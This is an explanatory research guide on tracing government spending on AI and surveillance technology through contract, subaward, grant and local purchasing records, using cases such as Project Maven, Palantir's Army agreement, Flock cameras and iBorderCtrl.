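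Company names containing "AI" probably affected the first batch most. The 2024 report lists 69 contracts for AI Solutions, about 15 percent of the 472 if all of them belong to that set. AI Signal Research was the top vendor by value. No vendor had more than four new contracts in the 2024 batch, so this error had largely gone by then. The first two batches may therefore understate how quickly real AI purchases were growing.

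### Why other totals are different

Deltek, a government market research company, found much steadier spending. Its *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) counted $5.6 billion in AI obligations to prime contractors over three fiscal years, the same figure the Open Contracting Partnership gives for that period. Spending grew only 6 percent from the first year to the last, peaking in the middle year.

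Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, reports a total of about $20.4 billion for the United States from 2013 to 2024, of which $15.9 billion is grants, $3.9 billion is contracts and about $650 million is other transaction agreements. Subtracting the cumulative total through 2021 from the total through 2024 leaves roughly $1.9 billion in contracts for the three years that Deltek studied, or $2.3 billion with other transaction agreements included.

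| Source | Period | What it counted | Obligations or spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 2005 to early 2023 | 806 contracts that name AI or machine learning | $536 million |
| Deltek | Fiscal 2022 to 2024 | Prime contracts that Deltek identified as AI | $5.6 billion |
| Stanford HAI | 2013 to 2024 | 3,347 contracts from a dictionary search with further checks | $3.9 billion |
| Denford and colleagues | September 2023 to March 2026 | 1,743 contracts with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the description | $7.2 billion |

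A longer list of search terms explains some of the differences. Stanford's contract total had reached about $2.6 billion by the end of 2022, almost five times CSET's total, even though CSET's search went back to 2005.

How each organisation counts a mixed contract probably matters just as much. Suppose an agency spends $40 million on general computer support, then adds an AI tool to the contract and spends another $10 million. An analyst who counts the whole contract will record $50 million. Stanford counts only transactions from the point where AI first appears, so it would record $10 million. Of that, the AI tool itself may have cost $2 million, and the rest may have gone on the same computer support as before. Stanford adopted this rule because agencies had increasingly been adding AI to older awards, which inflated its figures for earlier years.

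Deltek does not explain how it selected contracts or divided those that mix AI with other work. It attributed $3.5 billion of the $5.6 billion to orders under Alliant 2, a government-wide contract for information technology services of all kinds. It also linked the 2023 peak to extra orders under a few contracts, including a Defense programme for synchronising business technology. If Deltek counted these large orders in full, that could explain much of the gap between its figure and Stanford's.

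Deltek and Stanford agree more closely on who is buying. The Defense Department accounted for 72 percent of obligations in Deltek's data and 73 percent of Stanford's contracts and other transaction agreements for 2013 to 2024. The department's 98.9 percent share in the Brookings data is of potential value, which a few very large ceilings can dominate. In *Federal AI Adoption in 2026*, the software company BP3 mistakenly combined the total for one measure with the percentage for another, saying that federal AI spending had reached $7.2 billion and that 98.9 percent of it went to Defense.

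Both also show modest growth up to 2024. Stanford's annual contract figure rose from about $580 million in 2022 to $690 million in 2024. The much larger Brookings increase could still be real, since its latest batch includes all of 2025 and the start of 2026, which the other two don't cover. But it could also come from counting the full value of large mixed contracts. Settling the question would require the list of 1,743 contracts and the dates on which agencies committed the money.

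### Ceilings and Palantir's Army agreement

Potential value can grow greatly without any spending. Larson and colleagues found 226 new contracts with a ceiling of $15 million and 25 with a ceiling of $30 million, under which agencies had not yet obligated any money. Together they accounted for about $4.1 billion of the $4.6 billion total potential value. They suggested that officials had set these contracts at the highest value they could sign for, ready for later use. They also read the growth in such contracts as a shift from experimenting with AI to implementing it, but contracts with no money obligated are weak evidence of that shift.

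The ceilings of the remaining contracts add up to only about $420 million, but these contracts must account for all of the $675 million in obligations. A ceiling should never be lower than the money committed under it, so some ceilings were probably missing or wrong.

The best-known example of a high contract ceiling is the Army's 2025 agreement with Palantir, which sells data analysis software. It lets the Army buy up to $10 billion of the company's products and services over as many as ten years. SamSearch's *US Army Awards Palantir $10 Billion Enterprise Agreement for Data Modernization* puts obligations to Palantir across the whole federal government at more than $970.5 million in fiscal year 2025. Even that figure doesn't measure AI spending alone, since agencies also use Palantir's software to combine and search databases.

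Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026) reported that Palantir won $27 million in unclassified Defense obligations that year through commercial solutions openings, a simplified way of buying new technology. This was 40 percent of all unclassified obligations made through that method. Palantir's government business could accurately be put at $27 million, $970.5 million or $10 billion, depending on the buying method, the period and whether the money was committed or only possible.

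The Army's real commitment is the sum of the obligations on its orders under the agreement. Orders have their own ceilings, and adding those to the agreement's ceiling would count the same potential spending twice.

Shared ceilings can be even more misleading. Executive Gov, a trade publication, ranked a $20 billion agreement first among the five biggest defence AI contracts of 2025. It was a Treasury agreement for cybersecurity services with several suppliers. As with NASA's $20 billion computer agreement, adding up the suppliers' ceilings would inflate the total.

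News headlines often don't distinguish between an award's ceiling and the amount spent. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) covered awards that GAO describes as four other transaction agreements with leading AI companies, each with a $200 million ceiling. The Pentagon could therefore spend up to $800 million, but it would be inaccurate to say that it had.

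### When AI costs almost nothing

Low prices create the opposite problem, because an agency can spend almost nothing on AI that many people use. In April 2025 GSA launched OneGov, a programme that negotiates terms with technology companies for the whole government. GAO reports that GSA made agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that August. The opening prices were close to zero. OpenAI, for example, offered each agency a business version of ChatGPT for $1 for the first year.

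If one agency pays $1 for a chatbot that 40,000 employees use, and another pays $2 million for image analysis software that 12 people use, a ranking by spending would put the second agency far ahead. The first might not appear at all, because $1 is far below the reporting threshold.

An agency's ability to buy a chatbot also does not mean that all 40,000 of its employees use it. xAI announced in July 2025 that every federal agency could buy its tools through GSA's schedule, a catalogue of approved suppliers with pre-agreed prices, but each agency still had to decide whether to order them. When a licence costs $1, managers have little financial reason to cancel unused accounts.

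Introductory prices can also distort trends. If an agency pays $1 in the first year and $3 million when it renews at the normal price, it will appear from its spending to have adopted AI in the second year, even if the number of users fell. An agency can also stop using a model with hardly any change in spending. Denford and colleagues write that in 2026 the defence secretary labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its tools for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In their view, this effectively ended Anthropic's work with the whole federal government. An agency that had used Anthropic's model every day under a near-free licence could have stopped without any visible drop in its AI spending.

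## Finding the companies behind the named contractor

A contract record names the company the government pays, which is often not the company that made the AI. For example, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) bought image analysis from a reseller, Thundercat Technology. The software was Google's, and its stated purpose was to process thermal images from surveillance towers made by a third company, Anduril. Poulson (2021) explains in *Easy as PAI (Publicly Available Information)* that a FOIA request revealed Google's role. Jack Poulson, a former Google scientist, runs Tech Inquiry, a small non-profit that maps government contractors.

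### Why the maker's name is missing

Resellers already hold government contracts and handle the paperwork, so agencies can order through them quickly. By 2021 Amazon had sold CBP more than $57 million of cloud computing through Four Points Technology. It had also sold more than $44 million to US Citizenship and Immigration Services through JHC Technology, according to Poulson.

Cloud purchases can hide AI use even when the reseller's role is clear. Cloud providers charge for AI tools based on usage, and they run marketplaces where customers can subscribe to other companies' software. An agency may not need a new contract to turn on a face-matching tool in its existing account, in which case the record would still show a reseller supplying cloud services.

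For larger projects, the military often hires an integrator, a company that combines other firms' products and supplies engineers to make them work together. You can tell little from the integrator's name about whose models the military is getting. ECS Federal, which holds the Army AI contract examined earlier, is an integrator. ASGN, a staffing company, has owned it since 2018.

Even a company that sells directly may appear under an unfamiliar name. Blackbird.AI, which analyses disinformation, appeared in the records as SocialTrendly, and some of the money for the image recognition company Clarifai went to a subsidiary called NeuralNetOne. Joint ventures can be even harder to trace. Poulson could not identify ManTech's partners in ManTech TSG-2, which held a Navy contract for testing new technology.

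A name can also move from one company to another. When the defence contractor SAIC split in two in 2013, the parent renamed itself Leidos and the new company took the name SAIC. In *Reports of a Silicon Valley/Military Divide Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, Poulson (2020) needed a list of more than 60 company identifiers to assign old records to the right firm.

### Tracing the maker

The federal identifier in the award record is the best place to start. Searching for it on SAM.gov brings up the company's registration, which gives its legal name and should name any parent company. Until April 2022 the government used DUNS numbers, which belong to the private firm Dun & Bradstreet, so older research often lists only DUNS numbers.

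The next records to check are the subaward reports, which USAspending shows on a separate tab of each award's page. Their descriptions can be much more informative than the main record. For example, US Special Operations Command had committed about $1.6 million to a BAE Systems subsidiary for "Autonomy Enabled ISR" (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance). The subaward reports show that $235,000 of this went to smileML, a company that specialises in emotion recognition.

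Poulson called this a deployment of emotion recognition, but it shows only that a company known for one product received money on a surveillance contract. A separate $1.5 million Air Force award to smileML is better evidence of what the military was buying, because its description mentions emotion recognition.

If there are no subawards, a product name in the award description may identify the maker. The descriptions of later modifications may also help, because officials sometimes name a product only when they renew the contract. Company registers and acquisition announcements can show who owned the supplier on the date of the contract.

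The last step is to request the documents under FOIA. Writing in The American Prospect, Poulson advises quoting the contract number and asking for subawards and related emails as well as the contract. He estimates about an even chance of getting anything, after a year's wait and many follow-up calls, and expects heavy redactions. A successful request can produce a statement of work like the one that named Google in the Thundercat purchase.

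Two organizations on the same contract may have nothing to do with each other. C4ADS, a non-profit that researches illicit networks, sold data under a Defense Intelligence Agency contract that also paid the location data broker X-Mode. C4ADS told Poulson that it was unfamiliar with X-Mode and had never done business with it. A subaward can also name another intermediary rather than the group doing the work. The Fund for the City of New York received $150,000 under an Air Force contract, but it said it was only handling the money for the American Geographical Society, which was mapping the oceans.

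### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone footage with AI. In 2018 the press revealed that Google was working on it, and after employees protested, the company said it would not renew its contract. The Pentagon confirmed to the *New York Times* that Google was a subcontractor of ECS Federal. Anyone searching contract records for Google would have missed its role. Poulson told Stewart (2020), in *Contracts between Big Tech and the military can fly under the radar*, that the procurement records had "no mention of Google".

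A year later he used subaward data to identify three Maven-related ECS contracts, code-named Kubera, Pavement and Avalanche. The contract descriptions were little help. One for Kubera referred to research on AI hardware and software without mentioning Maven. But ECS had reported paying Rebellion Defense, a software company, $700,000 for work that included showing results in the "Maven Machine Human Teaming System".

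Another Kubera subaward paid for moving "Maven appliances" into SC2S. Poulson searched for that abbreviation and found it spelled out in an unrelated subaward for the F-22 fighter. SC2S was a secret-level cloud service run on Amazon's infrastructure. This kind of search works because many companies write these descriptions, and one company may explain a term that another does not.

The largest subcontractors in Poulson's list were mostly well-known technology companies. The amounts below are totals for the three contracts up to spring 2021.

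| Company | Subawards | Work described |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $31.6 million | Machine learning for drone video and wide-area aerial images |
| Clarifai | $25.2 million | Facial recognition, video analysis and satellite images |
| Palantir | $24.2 million | Software licences |
| Amazon Web Services | $19.2 million | Detecting objects in video, and forecasting for the COVID-19 response |
| General Atomics | $12.4 million | A prototype sensor with built-in AI |
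| Scale AI | $5.6 million | Tools for labelling objects in video |

The first four received about $100 million between them. Some of that money was for work other than drone surveillance, such as Amazon's COVID-19 work. Another subcontractor, CrowdAI, worked partly on detecting wildfires. The entry for Clarifai refers to the "Development of Facial Recognition", which is evidence of a purchase but not of use.

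Google is not on the list, probably because its work came before these contracts. Kubera, the earliest of the three, began on 28 September 2018, more than three months after Google announced its withdrawal, so Google's subaward would more likely have been under an earlier ECS contract. Poulson suggested that Google's work might be in an undisclosed subaward or in payments to Carahsoft, a reseller that carries Google products. But the Carahsoft payments date from 2020 and 2021, and Carahsoft sells products from many companies, so the payments are weak evidence of Google's involvement. The strongest evidence for Google's role in Maven is still the Pentagon's confirmation.

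*Data Fusion, "Publicly Available Information", and Project Maven* (Poulson, 2022) compares Poulson's list of contracts with a later report by the Pentagon's inspector general, which covered Maven contracts from September 2018 to February 2020. The inspector general's findings supported most of Poulson's reconstruction. They included three ECS contracts, Kubera, Pavement and Bronze. Avalanche started after that period, so it would not have appeared, but Bronze was not among the three contracts in the 2021 report. The inspector general also listed a contract with a company called MORSE and an agreement with Carnegie Mellon University, so a search limited to ECS would have missed part of the programme.

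The contract numbers for Kubera, Pavement and Avalanche all begin with W911QX, the code for one Army contracting office, as does the number of the 2025 ECS contract examined earlier. Other ECS awards from that office are therefore worth checking, though the shared code doesn't prove that any of them is for Maven.

Maven is now under the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and Palantir has Maven contracts of its own. ECS is still involved, and *The NGA Maven Program* (ECS, 2026) calls it the programme's "longstanding" prime integrator. ECS also claims, in a profile on a government purchasing site, to have fielded hundreds of operational algorithms for Maven. That is a supplier's advertising, but it relates more directly to deployment than anything in the award records.

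### Tech Inquiry's method and its limits

Poulson began with FOIA requests about Silicon Valley's military work. He faced long waits and heavy redactions, so he turned to contract data, partly to work out which documents to request. His 2020 report covered federal awards signed or changed between the start of 2016 and 4 July 2020.

Much of the work was cleaning up names. The records listed Microsoft under variants such as "microsoftcorporation" and "microsoft corporation sitz in redmond corporation". Tech Inquiry wrote more than 9,000 rules for correcting company names and more than 650 for agencies. It also recorded more than 5,000 links between companies and their parents, so that a total for Hewlett Packard Enterprise, for example, would include its subsidiary Cray.

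To find sales through resellers, Poulson searched award descriptions for company and product names and read the results. He then estimated the share of each award that went to the maker. If a reseller received $1 million for cloud services and support, and he judged that 80 percent was for Amazon's services, he would credit Amazon with $800,000. Awards that only mentioned a company stayed on the list with a share of zero.

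| Company | Awards to other firms that Poulson kept |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6,860 |
| Amazon | 477 |
| Google | 384 |
| Nvidia | 163 |
| Palantir | 26 |
| Anduril | 0 |

Poulson called these awards subcontracts, but most were ordinary government contracts with resellers, and they did not come from subaward reports. The counts also don't measure AI, since only 443 of Microsoft's awards were for cloud services and his search terms included "windows licenses". They do show that looking only at direct contracts can be misleading, because almost all of Amazon's cloud business with the Justice, Homeland Security and Defense departments went through other companies.

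Poulson's company rankings are less reliable. He ranked each company at each agency by money obligated, by the value of the options used so far and by potential value, then kept its best rank. This put Microsoft second at the Defense Information Systems Agency solely because of JEDI, a cloud contract with a $10 billion ceiling and no money obligated in the original award. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021. Poulson also did not have time to look for resellers' sales of IBM, Dell, Oracle and Cisco products, so he underestimated those companies.

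The 2021 report added subawards and extended the database to the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. These countries don't share a company identifier, so someone has to work out which names refer to the same firm and link them by hand. After Tech Inquiry linked the names for Ghost Robotics, which makes robot dogs, a single profile could show both a $280,000 subaward under the Navy contract with ManTech TSG-2 and A$1.2 million in sales to Australia's defence department.

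Tech Inquiry published its code and its lists of corrections, so others can check the links or reuse them. Its main weakness is that it depends heavily on Poulson. In 2020 he wrote that the organisation couldn't afford the roughly $500 a month needed to host a full copy of the federal database online, and he paid for that year's study himself. A company list maintained by hand also goes out of date with every merger, and users had no way to submit corrections when the site launched.

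The project continued to grow. An undated page, Disruption Network Institute's *Surveilling the Surveillance Industry*, says Poulson curates contracting records from more than 30 countries allied with the United States. About three years after the 2021 report, Poulson's *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* directed readers to Tech Inquiry's saved copies of two contracts that the Pentagon had removed from public databases. So the site was working in about 2024, but it may not be up to date in late 2026. Its US contract data came from the FPDS Atom feed, which GSA planned to retire this year, so the software would need changes to keep working. Users can check whether the site is current by looking up a recent award they have already found on SAM.gov.

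### How much the subaward reports miss

Prime contractors have to report their own subcontractors, and officials often don't check. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Department of Defense Small Business Subcontracting Requirements* (2022) examined 49 Pentagon contracts reserved for small businesses. On 34 of them, worth $497.9 million, the contractors had not reported subcontracts as required. The auditors identified up to 129 unreported subcontractors, which had received $107.7 million. They could not confirm that all 129 worked directly for a prime contractor, so fewer may have needed to be reported.

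Contracting officers told the auditors that they did not know about the reporting rules. In 11 contracts they had left out the clause that requires companies to report.

The law allows some gaps. At the time of the audit, the reporting duty applied to contracts of $30,000 or more and exempted companies with a gross income below $300,000 in the previous tax year. The definition of a subcontract also excludes long-term supply arrangements that benefit several contracts. An integrator that buys one company-wide subscription to an AI model and uses it on ten government projects might therefore have nothing to report.

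Subaward data are especially poor for research awards to small companies, a common route for new military AI. Arkin (2026) told a Senate committee in *Federal Information Transparency* that about 70 percent of second-phase awards in two federal small-business research programmes involved a subcontractor or consultant. Only 10 percent of the awards that GAO reviewed showed any subaward on USAspending. If both figures hold for the same 100 awards, 90 would have no subaward data, and about 60 of those would have involved a subcontractor or consultant. An empty subaward tab is therefore almost no evidence that a company did the work alone.

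GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* attributes the gap partly to exemptions, low-value subawards and different definitions of a first-tier subaward, so the 60 companies didn't necessarily all break the rules. Small-business representatives also told GAO that some companies don't know about or understand the requirement.

GAO found that 26 percent of grant subaward records unrelated to COVID-19 were probably duplicates, and Arkin mentions one record for $1 quintillion, far more than the world's annual economic output. These findings cover grants, not contracts, but companies reported both through the same system. GSA moved that reporting to SAM.gov in March 2025 and added automatic checks, which should catch some impossible amounts but can't detect subcontractors that nobody reported.

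### What companies disclose themselves

Companies listed on US stock exchanges file annual reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission. These usually include a list of important subsidiaries, which helps with matching names, and a "risk factors" section on what could harm the business. Palantir, for example, warns in this section that government customers can end contracts early. Such warnings help show how much a company depends on the state, but they aren't evidence that any agency has cancelled a contract.

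Palantir's annual report for 2024 shows that about $1.57 billion of its $2.87 billion in revenue came from government customers. That total covers armies, health services and other public bodies in several countries, so readers can't tell from it how much any one of them paid for a particular system. ASGN put ECS's revenue in a segment for all its federal government work, which combined Maven with ordinary computer services. Companies choose these categories to match how they manage the business, and a single AI product is usually too small to be reported separately.

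Lobbying reports can show what a company wants before it wins a contract. Lobbyists in Washington file them every quarter, naming the client, the bills and issues they worked on, and the agencies they contacted. Poulson found that by September 2021 Anduril had spent $1.4 million lobbying the federal government through one firm, Invariant. Each report gives only a total for the quarter, so readers can't tell how much was spent on a particular bill. The reports are especially useful for tracking companies that sell through other companies. In 2020, for example, Google had few direct federal contracts but did a great deal of registered lobbying.

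Companies House publishes British companies' accounts and the names of their directors and major owners. This is useful for looking up unfamiliar British companies in American subaward data. One such company, Eastern Advisory Group Limited, received about $190,000 for "engineering services" under a US Air Force contract. Poulson identified its director as Richard Connolly, an associate fellow at the British defence think tank RUSI, which suggests that the work was closer to research than engineering. The same search can identify the people behind an AI start-up.

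British accounts are less useful for measuring sales. Small companies can omit the profit and loss account from their published accounts, so even their total revenue may be missing. Larger subsidiaries of foreign companies do report revenue, but some of it may be payments from the parent for engineering or marketing. Their revenue could therefore rise because they hired more staff in London, even if they sold nothing more to the British government.

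## Following grants to research projects and local police

A federal grant record usually lists a state, city or university that hasn't bought anything yet, whereas a contract record lists a company that has sold something to the government. The agency's notice of funding opportunity (NOFO) can explain in detail what it wants to fund, but its record of the award may contain only a few general sentences. To trace a grant to a purchase, a researcher needs the notices on Grants.gov, the awards on USAspending and whatever the final buyer publishes.

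### AI in grant announcements

Bateyko and Levy (2025), in *One Bad NOFO?*, made the first large study of AI in these notices. They collected 40,514 notices that agencies outside defence and intelligence had posted between 2009 and 2024, and searched the full texts for 13 terms from White House AI policy, such as "machine learning" and "foundation model". They read the 633 matches and discarded irrelevant ones, such as a mention in a standard appendix, which left 407 notices, about 1 percent of the total.

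| What the notice funded or encouraged | Notices | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Research on AI | 124 | Recognising common objects at an emergency site |
| AI as an optional tool for another goal | 109 | Identifying tenants at risk of eviction |
| Education and training | 108 | Apprenticeships in AI jobs |
| Building or using an AI tool | 60 | Software that finds faults in home heaters |
| Work with AI businesses | 6 | Partnerships with companies on natural disasters |

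The 60 notices for building or using a tool are the best leads for finding deployments. Bateyko and Levy also found 25 notices in areas where AI could affect people's rights. In one from 2016, the Justice Department's research arm wanted recipients to predict which people on probation or parole would reoffend.

Only nine notices set conditions on AI itself. One required developers of tools against human trafficking to submit their prototypes for outside auditing. Federal agencies that buy high-impact AI for their own use must assess its effects and test it before use, but these rules don't cover grants. A city that buys face recognition with a federal grant may therefore never write an impact assessment, which a researcher could have requested if a federal agency had bought the system.

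The true number of AI notices is certainly higher than 407. Agencies don't have to attach the full text on Grants.gov, and the two big science funders, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, are missing from the data. The search terms also didn't include "facial recognition" or "licence plate reader".

Bateyko and Levy then tried to match the notices to spending. Both kinds of record carry an assistance listing number, but this identifies a funding programme, which can issue many notices. Some notices are also filed under several numbers because of clerical errors. For fiscal year 2024, they searched 31,508 transactions and found AI terms under 36 of the 55 programme numbers on their list. They write that a third of spending records lacked AI terms, but this is the share of programmes, not of records. If one matching transaction was enough to count a programme,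 the share of individual records that mention AI could be tiny.

Spending records may not show when grant money pays for AI surveillance. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) gave public housing officials a grant to reduce crime, and some of them bought security cameras. The *Washington Post* reported in 2023 that officials had used cameras to watch tenants, sometimes with face recognition. Bateyko and Levy found no mention of cameras or face recognition in HUD's spending records. The officials had broken no rules, but HUD banned automated surveillance in later grants.

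### From Washington to a police purchase

The Homeland Security Grant Program is one place to start for a researcher who wants to know which sheriffs have used federal money to buy licence plate readers, cameras with software that reads the plates of passing cars. DHS's *Notice of Funding Opportunity (NOFO) Fiscal Year 2025 Homeland Security Grant Program* (2025) offered about $1 billion through an expected 56 awards. Only one agency in each state or territory could apply, so police forces do not appear in the main award records. For two of the programme's three parts, the state had to pass at least 80 percent of the money to local or tribal governments.

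FEMA, the federal emergency agency that runs the programme, publishes a list of equipment that recipients may buy. The list includes licence plate readers (*03OE-01-ALPR*). Under Operation Stonegarden, the part of the programme for border security, recipients must submit a detailed justification and get approval before buying one. Those justifications would be worth requesting under FOIA.

The state agency holds the next set of records. The 2025 notice "strongly encouraged" states to collect less information from local applicants, which may leave fewer documents to request, but some state paperwork is still useful. The Mississippi Office of Homeland Security's form for local recipients, for example, includes two agreements on licence plate readers, one of them about sharing intelligence. The signed copies should identify the police forces involved.

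The state then makes a subaward to the local force. Palm Beach County's *Agenda Item Summary* (2024) includes one of these agreements, in which Florida promised the county sheriff $495,000 from Operation Stonegarden. It gives the federal award number, EMW-2023-SS-00058-S01, which leads to Florida's grant on USAspending, and the sheriff's federal identifier, which helps find the subaward. It also gives the sheriff's total funding as "$1,353.959". This presumably means $1,353,959, but a program could easily record it as $1,354.

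In this case the money was for overtime, including patrols of the county's waterways. A grant for plate readers would have had the same programme number, because 97.067 covers everything in the Homeland Security Grant Program. The county's budget entry, "Transfer to Sheriff's Fund 1902", would also fit either use.

Federal spending records end at that transfer, because USAspending doesn't cover a sheriff's payment to a camera company. The supplier's name is in the sheriff's purchase orders and invoices. Florida normally reimburses the sheriff for costs and must accept the work in writing before paying, so the state should have paperwork too. A public records request to the sheriff or the state could produce these documents.

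Such requests are best made early, because the sheriff generally must keep the records for only three years after the final spending report. Older documents sometimes survive because a campaign group saved them. The American Civil Liberties Union's website still has the Texas Department of Public Safety's *2011 Sub-Recipient Agreement for El Paso County* (2011), which covers $767,766 from the same border programme.

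National totals are even harder to find. Privacy SOS's *On surveillance tech grants for police* reports that requests to three federal departments in 2012 failed to establish how much the departments had granted for licence plate readers. One reason, according to a Senate report from that year, was that DHS did not require itemised budgets from recipients of its urban security grants.

Some Justice Department grants go directly to cities rather than through the state. The National Police Funding Database, a project of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, collects records of these awards. Milwaukee received $6 million and Memphis $963,000 for police technology. The descriptions of both awards are standard text about the programme and name no product, but they refer to a statement that Congress published with its spending law, which is the next place to look. The description of a $103,371 award to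 Boulder, Colorado, clearly mentions virtual reality training.

The database carries a warning against adding up its amounts because it mixes grants with subawards. If a county receives $1 million and passes $400,000 of it to a city, adding the two records gives $1.4 million, counting the $400,000 twice.

More of this money may soon go to AI. KTTZ's *The Justice Department is linking public safety money to immigration enforcement* (2026) reported that the department was offering nearly $1 billion in grants to cities and police forces willing to work with federal immigration officers. About $300 million of new money will go to two to four midsize cities, which can spend it on drones and AI, according to WCLK (2026). This is slightly more than the almost $290 million the department announced in one round of its main grant programme for state and local justice. In June 2026 the department had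 not yet published all the transparency and privacy rules for the technology, according to Biometric Update's *US DoJ 'Model Cities' initiative links policing technology to federal enforcement priorities*.

Police may keep using equipment after the grant that paid for it ends. On 1 September 2026, Dallas police announced they would stop using more than 300 cameras from Flock Safety, which sells licence plate readers. Cardona (2026) noted in *Dallas Police Department to stop using more than 300 of its Flock cameras* that the city council was about to consider cancelling Flock's funding. The state grant for the cameras ended two weeks later. By then the police were looking for ways to keep them running, according to Freemon and Yager (2026) in *Dallas Police looking for ways to keep over 300 Flock cameras operational*. On 23 September, Cardona (2026) reported in *Dallas seeks more than $3M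 in public safety grants* that the department planned to continue using Flock cameras.

A rejected grant can mislead in the same way. Commissioners in Tom Green County, Texas, accepted part of a $127,762 state grant but removed the money for Flock cameras. The sheriff's chief deputy told them the sheriff would pay for the cameras from his own budget, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Defiant Sheriff Vows to Install Flock Cameras With or Without Approval*.

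### State and city purchasing records

At the local level, researchers can sometimes get the contract itself. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Of these provisions, 77 percent were boilerplate, such as clauses on who pays if someone sues. Another 5.3 percent concerned transparency, 3.0 percent cybersecurity, and 2.4 percent fairness and accountability.

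These percentages amount to about 200 transparency provisions and 90 on fairness and accountability, or less than one of each per contract on average. Kim and Kesari don't give the share of contracts with at least one, so a few carefully drafted contracts could contain most of them. The percentages are also a weak measure of quality, since one strong audit clause may be worth more than ten vague ones. The transparency provisions matter most for tracking because they include audit rights and reporting duties. A supplier that has to report on its system creates documents that someone can later request.

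Michigan's experience suggests what can happen when contracts lack meaningful provisions for bias testing or independent audits. From 2013 to 2015, the state's automated system for unemployment benefits wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of fraud. According to Kim and Kesari, neither the contract for that system nor the one for its replacement had such provisions. They give the original contract's value as $47 million in one place and $52 million in another, so the figure needs to be checked against the contract.

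Many state purchases have no solicitation in the buying state because they are made through cooperative purchasing, in which a lead state negotiates a contract and other states buy under it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, found 621 AI contracts across all 50 states. Kim and Kesari report that more than four in five of the contracts in the center's data went through a single cooperative programme, NASPO ValuePoint. When the buying state has no solicitation, researchers can look for the lead state's documents, which for many of these agreements are in Utah.

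Cities use similar shortcuts. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities. Some cities bring every contract to the city council, which creates public agenda papers, while others don't. Employees could often buy cheap AI tools with a government payment card, and some cities "piggybacked" on another government's contract without renegotiating it. In one city, an IT leader could see little of what departments bought below a five-figure limit. An outsider is unlikely to find a purchase in a contract database if the city's own IT staff can't see it.

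Gifts may leave no spending record. Johnson and colleagues mention that Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive policing software for free. The digital rights group EFF warns in *Related Content* that vendors, federal agencies and wealthy donors have long helped police get "free" surveillance equipment without local oversight. The interviews can't establish how common any of this is, because the researchers found the cities through personal contacts and most participants worked in larger cities.

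### The Atlas of Surveillance

The Atlas of Surveillance, a database run by EFF and the University of Nevada, Reno, avoids some of these gaps by starting with the police. It lists which US forces have which technologies, including drones, face recognition, licence plate readers and predictive policing. It draws on news stories, press releases, council minutes and other public documents, so it can include equipment that a force received as a gift.

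Atlas of Surveillance's *Methodology* says that volunteers and students do much of the work. An online tool assigns each person one place and one technology, such as body cameras in Tulsa. Many of these assignments start from purchase records collected by GovSpend, the spending-data company. The volunteer spends 20 to 30 minutes looking for evidence and records the result. Student interns and EFF staff then check each entry.

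The Atlas also includes data collected by others. EFF added more than 300 agencies that use Flock cameras, using data the Raleigh *News & Observer* had collected. The Atlas is therefore a poor measure of how fast a technology is spreading, because one newspaper's project can cause a jump in entries. EFF launched the site in 2020 with about 5,500 data points. By August 2026 it had more than 15,000 in over 6,000 jurisdictions, according to Atlas of Surveillance's *About* page.

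An entry is good evidence that a force acquired a technology at some point, but the force may since have abandoned it without any press coverage. In Dallas, a volunteer who found only the announcement of 1 September would have missed the effort to keep the cameras. EFF has had particular trouble with face recognition because some local governments abruptly froze or banned it. A police force with no entry for a technology may still have it, and EFF calls its findings "the tip of the iceberg".

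### Research awards that come before a purchase

Governments also fund AI long before it goes on sale. In the United States, the Small Business Innovation Research programme pays small companies to develop technology that agencies may want. The first phase tests whether an idea is feasible, and the second usually pays for a prototype. In the third, an agency can buy the result or fund more development without holding a new competition, using money from outside the programme.

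The programme's website, SBIR.gov, publishes a summary of each first- and second-phase award. These summaries are often much more informative than the short descriptions in contract records, and they can show what an agency wants years before it buys anything. But many prototypes never become products. Few of the awards have any subaward data, so the records also give little information about who did the work.

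To find out whether research led to a purchase, a researcher can search for later contracts with the same company. Federal contract records have a code for each phase of the programme. A third-phase contract is the best lead, but its description needs careful reading because the contract may only pay for more research.

Homeland Security also funds start-ups through its Silicon Valley Innovation Program, which began in 2015. The programme pays companies in stages, from a first demonstration to tests with one of the department's agencies. In press releases, the department often announces the company, the amount and the problem it wants to solve. These releases are useful because the programme relies on other transaction agreements, which agencies report inconsistently. A test at a border crossing is better evidence of an agency's interest than a laboratory prototype, but the agency can still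 decide not to buy.

### CORDIS and iBorderCtrl

The European Union publishes its research grants in a database called CORDIS. A typical entry gives a project's aims, dates, partners and results, and how much EU money each partner received. This is far more detail than most US grant records offer, and it has made the database popular with people investigating border technology.

One of the best-known projects in it is iBorderCtrl, which received about €4.5 million and ran from September 2016 to August 2019. Travellers would answer an animated border guard's questions over a webcam before their trip. Software would look for signs of lying in their facial movements and help produce a risk score for the human border guards. According to CORDIS, a technology company in Luxembourg led the project, and the partners included Manchester Metropolitan University, the Hungarian police and Latvia's border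 guard.

CORDIS did not include many of the project's internal documents, such as its ethical and legal assessments. Patrick Breyer, a German politician who joined the European Parliament in 2019, asked the EU's research agency for them. It refused most of his request in order to protect the partners' commercial interests, and he sued.

The EU's General Court ruled partly in Breyer's favor in December 2021. It found that the agency should have released the parts of the documents not covered by commercial confidentiality and had failed to deal with his request for documents about the project's approval. But the court let the agency withhold the rest. It accepted that the public had an interest in debating such technology, but thought publishing the research results could satisfy that interest. The Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal in September 2023. Researchers can therefore expect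 to get general ethical and legal discussion from projects like this, but perhaps not the details of how a system works.

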